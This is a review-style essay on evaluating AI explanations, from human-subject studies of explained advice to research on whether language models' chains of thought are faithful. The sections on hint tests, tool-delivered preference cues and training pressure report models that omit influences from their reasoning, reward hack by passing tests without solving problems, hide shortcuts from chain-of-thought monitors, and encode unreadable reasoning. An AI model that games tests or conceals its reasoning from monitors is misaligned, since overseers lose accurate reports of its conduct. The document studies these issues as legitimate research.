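Many explanations are meant to help people decide when to accept a model's advice, which is different from predicting the model. Several studies had reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained itself. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51 percent accuracy alone and 75 percent with the AI's help, but the AI alone reached 87 percent. Anything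 that made people agree with the AI more often would have looked like an improvement.

Bansal and colleagues, who include one of LIME's developers, chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as the words LIME scored highest.

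On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89 percent, and those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer reached 88 percent. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing just the recommendation and confidence in any of the three tasks.

The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted its advice more often in both cases. On book reviews, however, these explanations raised accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot these mistakes without help, so they may have learned to rely on the AI less.

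Some of the explanations in this experiment could not have been faithful, because people wrote them. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones, and showed participants the argument for whichever answer the AI recommended. On beer reviews, 70 percent of participants who saw expert explanations found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence. But participants who saw expert explanations did not make significantly better decisions than those who saw LIME's highlights.

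*HIVE* (2021) found something similar for images. In studies with nearly 1,000 people, explanations from four methods raised trust even in wrong predictions and did not help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE's design for asking participants to rate vague qualities on fine scales and for hiding information that some of the classifiers use. Neither criticism applies to the study by Bansal and colleagues, which counted correct decisions.

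Explanations may add so little because they rarely tell people anything new. For example, when an explanation highlights a word in a beer review, the participant has already read that word. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment on classifying reviews and found that none of the explanations offered much information beyond what participants already had. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people's ability to check a claim themselves predicts their reliance on AI better than whether they receive an explanation.

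### A small average effect

The most recent meta-analysis, Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), supports this view. Haag combined 33 studies from 27 articles and measured effects in standard deviations, which makes different tasks comparable.

| Comparison | Participants | Effect on accuracy | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
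| AI advice with explanations against AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Most of the benefit comes from the advice rather than the explanation. Participants' accuracy in the beer experiment had a standard deviation of 5 or 6 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 standard deviations would be about half a percentage point.

Even that estimate may be too high, because the added effect of explanations was 0.05 (not significant) in studies with a low risk of bias and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant at the usual threshold. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples. His analysis excludes studies in which people predict the model, so it cannot show whether explanations improve simulatability. It also measures only accuracy, although an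 explanation might save time or help someone contest a decision.

Collecting a person's judgement and an AI's independently, then combining them, may work better than showing the person an explained recommendation. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found this procedure more accurate than explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons. The exceptions came from the fake hotel reviews, where people's own judgements were barely better than guessing.

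### How many papers test with people

Experiments like these are rare, though nobody knows exactly how rare. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 had titles or abstracts with phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". They read these 253 and found that 128 had tested explanations with people, or 0.7 percent of all the papers found.

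The true share is probably higher, because Suh and colleagues did not read the other 18,001 papers. Their search terms also leave out "user study", one of the most common names for such an experiment. The abstract by Bansal and colleagues describes "user studies" but contains none of the required phrases, so the search would have counted their paper as having no human testing. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7 percent. Nauta and colleagues, who found 22 percent, read every paper in their sample, but it covered only new methods from leading conferences.

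The count also depends on what qualifies as a test. *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) cites an earlier review in which 59 percent of papers had an informal user study and only 9 percent had a thorough evaluation with well-defined measures. Many of the 128 studies that Suh and colleagues found were weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Some asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or compared the method with an alternative that contained obvious errors.

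### Tests with medical experts

Medicine has a growing number of studies with the intended users, but doctors' time is scarce and most studies are small. In *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*, Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues reviewed 42 papers from 2018 to 2023. Most had ten or fewer participants, and 29 reported no test of statistical significance. None had registered its plan in advance, which would have made it harder to report only the favourable results. In 24 of the papers, doctors gave opinions about the explanations without making decisions about patients.

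Babakov and colleagues classed the reported effect as positive in half of the papers, mixed in a third, "non-positive" in only one paper and unclear in the rest. Papers without significance tests were slightly more likely to report success than papers with them (54 percent against 46 percent), but with so few papers this difference means little. The choice of comparison is a bigger problem. Sixteen papers assessed explanations without comparing them with anything, and only two compared an AI that gave explanations with the same AI without them. The other designs cannot separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction.

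Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies with a median of ten clinicians. They rated only eight as low risk of bias, partly because they automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk. Of the studies that measured clinicians' decisions, 68 percent reported a benefit, but that figure includes benefits that came from the AI's predictions rather than its explanations. In one of these studies, the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons rose from 82.5 percent to 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction alone, and to 88.5 percent with the prediction and SmoothGrad maps. The further gain from the maps was not significant.

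Studies that isolate the effect of explanations have had mixed results. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, and a model's estimates reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further overall, but some clinicians did better with them and others did worse. Those who did better tended to call the explanations helpful, so a person's overall opinion of the explanations may be more informative than the ratings of single explanations that Hase and Bansal collected.

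In Ud Din and colleagues' review, about three quarters of the studies that measured clinicians' understanding or trust reported an improvement, but the evidence on safety is less reassuring. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from an AI's mistakes, and just two of those found that they did. Both used explanations designed for that purpose, such as arguments for competing diagnoses. In another of the six, the researchers chose cases where the AI was wrong, and clinicians followed its advice in 86 percent of them.

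## Language models that explain themselves in words

A language model used to decide loan applications can also write an explanation of its decisions. The explanation will usually be fluent, but nothing in the generation process checks it against the computation behind the decision, so it is heuristic, just as a heat map is. Written explanations are also harder to test than heat maps, because few of the metrics for judging explanations suit text.

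A language model can explain an answer after giving it, or it can first write a chain of thought that works towards the answer step by step. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought. Only reasons written before an answer can affect it, but even a chain of thought may just justify an answer that the model would have given anyway.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that current chains of thought are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They would still use chains of thought for communication and for monitoring models, but they want anyone who presents one as an explanation to test its faithfulness and report the result.

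### The hint test

Researchers can test a model's explanation by adding an influence themselves and checking whether the explanation mentions it, even though they cannot list everything that influenced the answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) used cues such as suggesting an answer in the question or arranging the worked examples so that the right option was always A. These cues changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

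Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) developed the idea into a test for reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Young's version has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. Pick one of the wrong options at random, and ask the question again with a hint that points to it.
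3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The result is the share of switches that the model acknowledged:

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\#\{\text{switched to the hinted answer and acknowledged the hint}\}}{\#\{\text{switched to the hinted answer}\}}$$

Suppose a model answers B, then switches to C when the question adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If its chain of thought gives scientific reasons for C but doesn't mention the professor, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

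Young reports that Chen, Benton and colleagues found rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1, both models from early 2025. In Young's own test, the rates ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were not strongly related to model size.

These figures come from a single judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4, which decided whether each chain of thought depended on the hint. Young classified the same cases with a pipeline that first searched for keywords, then sent the remaining cases to a panel of three other models. The last two columns give the percentage of switches that each procedure counted as acknowledged.

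| Hint | Switches | Single judge | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| An expert believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |
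| All five | 10,276 | 69.7 | 82.6 |

The results of the two procedures differ most for the expert's opinion. A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, even if the chain of thought then gives other reasons for the answer. The choice of procedure also affects how the models rank, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the pipeline and seventh under the single judge.

The wording of the hints probably matters too. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test, almost twice its earlier rate. Young's hints were more explicit than those of Chen, Benton and colleagues, and Young acknowledges that this may have raised the rates. So the higher figures for newer models are weak evidence that chains of thought have become more faithful.

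Some switches may also be unrelated to the hint, because a model that is unsure of its answer can change it for other reasons. Young's sixth hint, which only moved the target option to position A, produced 186 switches in almost 6,000 attempts. If unrelated switches were that common for the first hint in the table, they would make up more than a quarter of its 650 cases, and an explanation that left out the hint would be correct in those cases.

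Many people see only the final answer, which is less informative than the chain of thought. By a keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

### Cues in emails and other documents

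Language models increasingly work as agents that look things up, so their answers may be influenced by a document instead of the user's question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. The models discussed questions such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt contained a cue to the user's views, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Some cues stated the preference in a summary, while others left the model to infer it from raw material such as emails.

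They counted a chain of thought as faithful only if it recorded the decision to tailor the answer to the user. All 15 models did this less often when the cue came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The researchers also calculated how often an answer matched the preference without any such record:

$$\text{unrecorded} = \text{share that follow the preference} \times (1 - \text{share of those that record the decision})$$

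If half of a model's answers follow the preference and 60 percent of those record the decision, the share of all answers that follow the preference without recording the decision is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Depending on the model, this share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for cues from tools than for cues in the user's message.

The unrecorded share may be too high, because some of those cases may involve no decision to follow the user's preference. Each question had two sides, and the researchers used each side equally often as the preference. A model that ignored the preference and picked a side could therefore match it half the time, and between 43 and 58 percent of the answers they counted did match.

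Gema and colleagues also told the models to name the source of each piece of information and describe how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between cues from tools and cues in user messages for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven models where it narrowed, this was mostly because the models did worse on cues in the user's message.

Finally, another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the exchanges and scored how strongly each answer was tailored to the user. Its AUROC, the probability that it gives a tailored answer a higher score than an untailored one, was 0.71 to 0.73, where guessing gives 0.5. Seeing the chain of thought as well as the question and answer added only 0.01 to 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, and no detectable amount when the cue came through a tool.

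### Consistent, complete or faithful

A hint test compares what a model writes in two situations without examining how it produced either text. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, therefore argue that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not whether its explanations are faithful. Different parts of a network could produce the answer and the explanation, even if the two are always consistent. Parcalabescu and Frank add that a model can hardly mention a cue it does not recognise as one, so some omissions may not indicate a fault in the explanation.

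"On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations" reports that existing tests gave widely different results when run on 11 language models and five tasks. It also proposes a measure, CC-SHAP, that requires no changes to the input. CC-SHAP uses SHAP to score how much each word of the input contributed to the answer, does the same for the explanation, and compares the two sets of scores. If "income" contributed most to a refusal but "postcode" contributed most to the text explaining it, the explanation would score poorly.

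CC-SHAP looks more closely at how a model handles its input, but Parcalabescu and Frank present it as another measure of consistency. It also relies on SHAP, which is a heuristic method. Sparse autoencoders go further by describing a model's internal activity, but Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that these descriptions are only approximate.

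Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, make a different objection. They argue that any readable account of a large network has to leave things out, so a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. To test this, they took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had contributed to it. The answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases in many of their settings, and in up to 60 percent for one small Llama model.

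The result shows that the text affected the answer, but not that the text was accurate. A chain of thought that ends with "so the answer is C" could pass just because the model repeats the letter.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated many chains of thought for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ would mention the hint. For a professor's opinion, this chance was close to 90 percent for one model at $k = 16$, but below 50 percent for two others. For hints in tags or visual marks, it hardly rose with $k$. They interpret the rise for the professor's opinion as a sign of incompleteness. But if a model mentions the hint in only one chain of thought in ten, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is already

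$$1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 0.81$$

An applicant receives one explanation, not 16, and would usually get one that leaves the hint out.

Their strongest evidence comes from an analysis that separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain of thought. Part of the effect passed through the text even when the text never mentioned the hint. For instance, the professor's opinion could lead the model to write a one-sided argument for C, which could then lead it to answer C. The argument would help produce the answer, but a reader would not learn why it was one-sided. An omission like this is serious in a credit denial, because US lenders are not allowed to leave out a principal reason.

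### When the answer depends on the reasoning

A chain of thought should be more informative when the model needs it to solve the task. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each word it writes. If a problem needs more than that, the model can write down intermediate results and use them later. A reader can then check the steps, and a mistake in one of them should affect the answer.

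In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether models' answers depend on their written chains of thought by cutting the chains short, rewording them, replacing them with dots or inserting mistakes. In a simplified example from Parcalabescu and Frank, a model has to calculate 3! and writes 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. The tester changes the 6 in the text to 8, and the model still answers 6. That could mean the model never used its written calculation, or that the question was easy enough to answer without it. Parcalabescu and Frank note that chains of thought improved performance only marginally in the original experiments, so the test could not show which explanation was right. According to Young, the main finding was that the text's influence on the answer varies considerably from task to task.

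There is reason to doubt a language model's explanations of judgements such as loan decisions. The model could probably accept or refuse a simple application without writing anything down, so its stated reasons may be additions to a decision it would have made anyway. There is more reason to trust the text when the task is a long calculation, but people have less need for a separate explanation when they can check the calculation.

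Even a necessary chain of thought can leave out why the model took one route instead of another. Young also cites work by Roger and Greenblatt in which language models encoded reasoning in text in a way that human readers could not interpret. Lyu and colleagues have the model translate the question into a computer program, then run the program to get the answer. The answer provably follows from the program, but this does not explain how the model arrived at the program. Young points out that the method does not extend to open-ended questions, which are hard to express in code.

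Omissions and inconsistencies also occur when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' responses to standard test questions, such as a model giving the same answer to two logically opposite questions with a different argument each time. At least one of those answers must be wrong, and the changing arguments suggest that something other than the stated reasoning determined them. Models trained to reason at length did better but were not entirely faithful.

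### When training puts pressure on the text

Training can unintentionally make chains of thought less informative. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score in training through a shortcut its developers did not want, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Young reports that when training increased a model's use of such shortcuts, Chen, Benton and colleagues found them mentioned in its chains of thought less than 2 percent of the time.

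Penalising shortcuts that appear in the chain of thought might seem an obvious remedy. Google estimated the effect of training directly on the chain of thought by analysing an existing small training run. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of the solutions that are typical of shortcuts | Rose by 26 percent |
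| Words about shortcuts in the chain of thought | Fell by 61 percent |
| Share of shortcuts that the chain of thought did not mention | Rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent |

The solutions indicate that shortcuts became more common, but anyone who monitored only the chains of thought would have seen far fewer words about them and might have concluded that the model was taking fewer. The chains of thought were still of some use, since they mentioned 63.6 percent of the shortcuts at the end.

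Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the chain of thought was hidden from the training process, which supports Google's conclusion that the pressure on the text caused the decline. The evidence is limited because it comes from one small run that did not contribute to any released model.

The finding also complicates the hint test. A developer could get a high faithfulness rate by training a model to mention hints, without making the rest of its reasoning any more accurate. Zaman and Srivastava warn that relying on hint tests could encourage such training.

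### Marking explanations against a model checker

Language models can also explain the decisions of other systems, and for some of these systems a computer can calculate the relevant facts exactly. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, used such facts to grade the models' answers. They considered systems that make a series of decisions under uncertainty, such as how to cross slippery ice to a goal without falling into a hole.

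A model checker is a program that takes a complete description of such an environment and works through all the possible situations. For each situation $s$ and action $a$, it calculates $Q(s,a)$, the probability of reaching the goal if the system takes that action and acts as well as possible afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the action leads to situation $s'$, and $V(s')$ is the best achievable probability of success from there. Suppose moving right succeeds 80 percent of the time and leads to a square with a 0.9 chance of reaching the goal. The rest of the time, the system slides into a hole, where the chance is 0. Moving right then has a 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 chance of success. If the only other move is down, with a 0.5 chance, the explanation "it moved right because that gave the best chance of success"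 contains a true claim about the environment, while "it moved right because that was safe" contains a false one, since the system could have slid into the hole.

Gross and Spieker broke explanations down into such claims and turned them into ten types of question. A language model might have to name the best or worst action, rank all the actions, estimate the chance of success, or say which of two situations is safer. It received a written description of the environment and replied in a fixed format that a program could mark. The researchers used up to 20 cases of each type and favoured those they expected to be hardest.

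They tested three open-weight models in seven environments, alongside a program that answered at random. The table gives error rates in percent, calculated by subtracting each average score from 100.

| Environment | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 1B | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River-crossing puzzle | 1 | 31 | 52 | 36 |
| Measuring water with jugs | 2 | 32 | 66 | 48 |
| Pickup and delivery | 10 | 25 | 52 | 43 |
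| Stock trading | 10 | 22 | 66 | 55 |
| Slippery ice | 18 | 24 | 58 | 58 |
| Controlling a dam | 26 | 37 | 57 | 58 |
| Job scheduling | 41 | 36 | 46 | 47 |
| Average | 15 | 30 | 57 | 49 |

Qwen3.5, the only one of the three with a step-by-step reasoning mode, was clearly the best overall. But its error rate ranged from 1 percent on the river-crossing puzzle to 41 percent on job scheduling, where it was only slightly better than random, so a model's accuracy in one environment is a poor predictor of its accuracy in another. Accuracy also varied by type of question. On the river-crossing puzzle, Gemma 4 31B always named the best action correctly but scored only 40 percent for naming the worst. It could therefore correctly explain why one move was right and still give a wrong warning about the alternatives.

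The error rates almost certainly include partial credit for near misses, rather than just counting wrong answers. Random answers scored as much as 75 percent for estimating an exact probability, which would hardly be possible otherwise.

The finding that the smallest model did worse than random is also weakly supported. In four of the environments, the random program got either all or none of the comparisons between two situations right, which suggests there were very few of them. Without those comparisons, Gemma 3 1B would average about 50 percent and random answers about 47 percent.

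Gross and Spieker argue that a model that fails these questions cannot give well-founded explanations of any system acting in the environment. This is a reasonable minimum requirement, but a model that passes may still give unfaithful explanations, because the questions test its knowledge of the environment, not of why a particular system made its choice. For example, a system trained to cross the ice might move right because it always does so in the top row, in a position where moving right is also the best action. The explanation "it moved right because that gave the best chance of success" would then be correct about the chance of success but wrong about why the system moved right.
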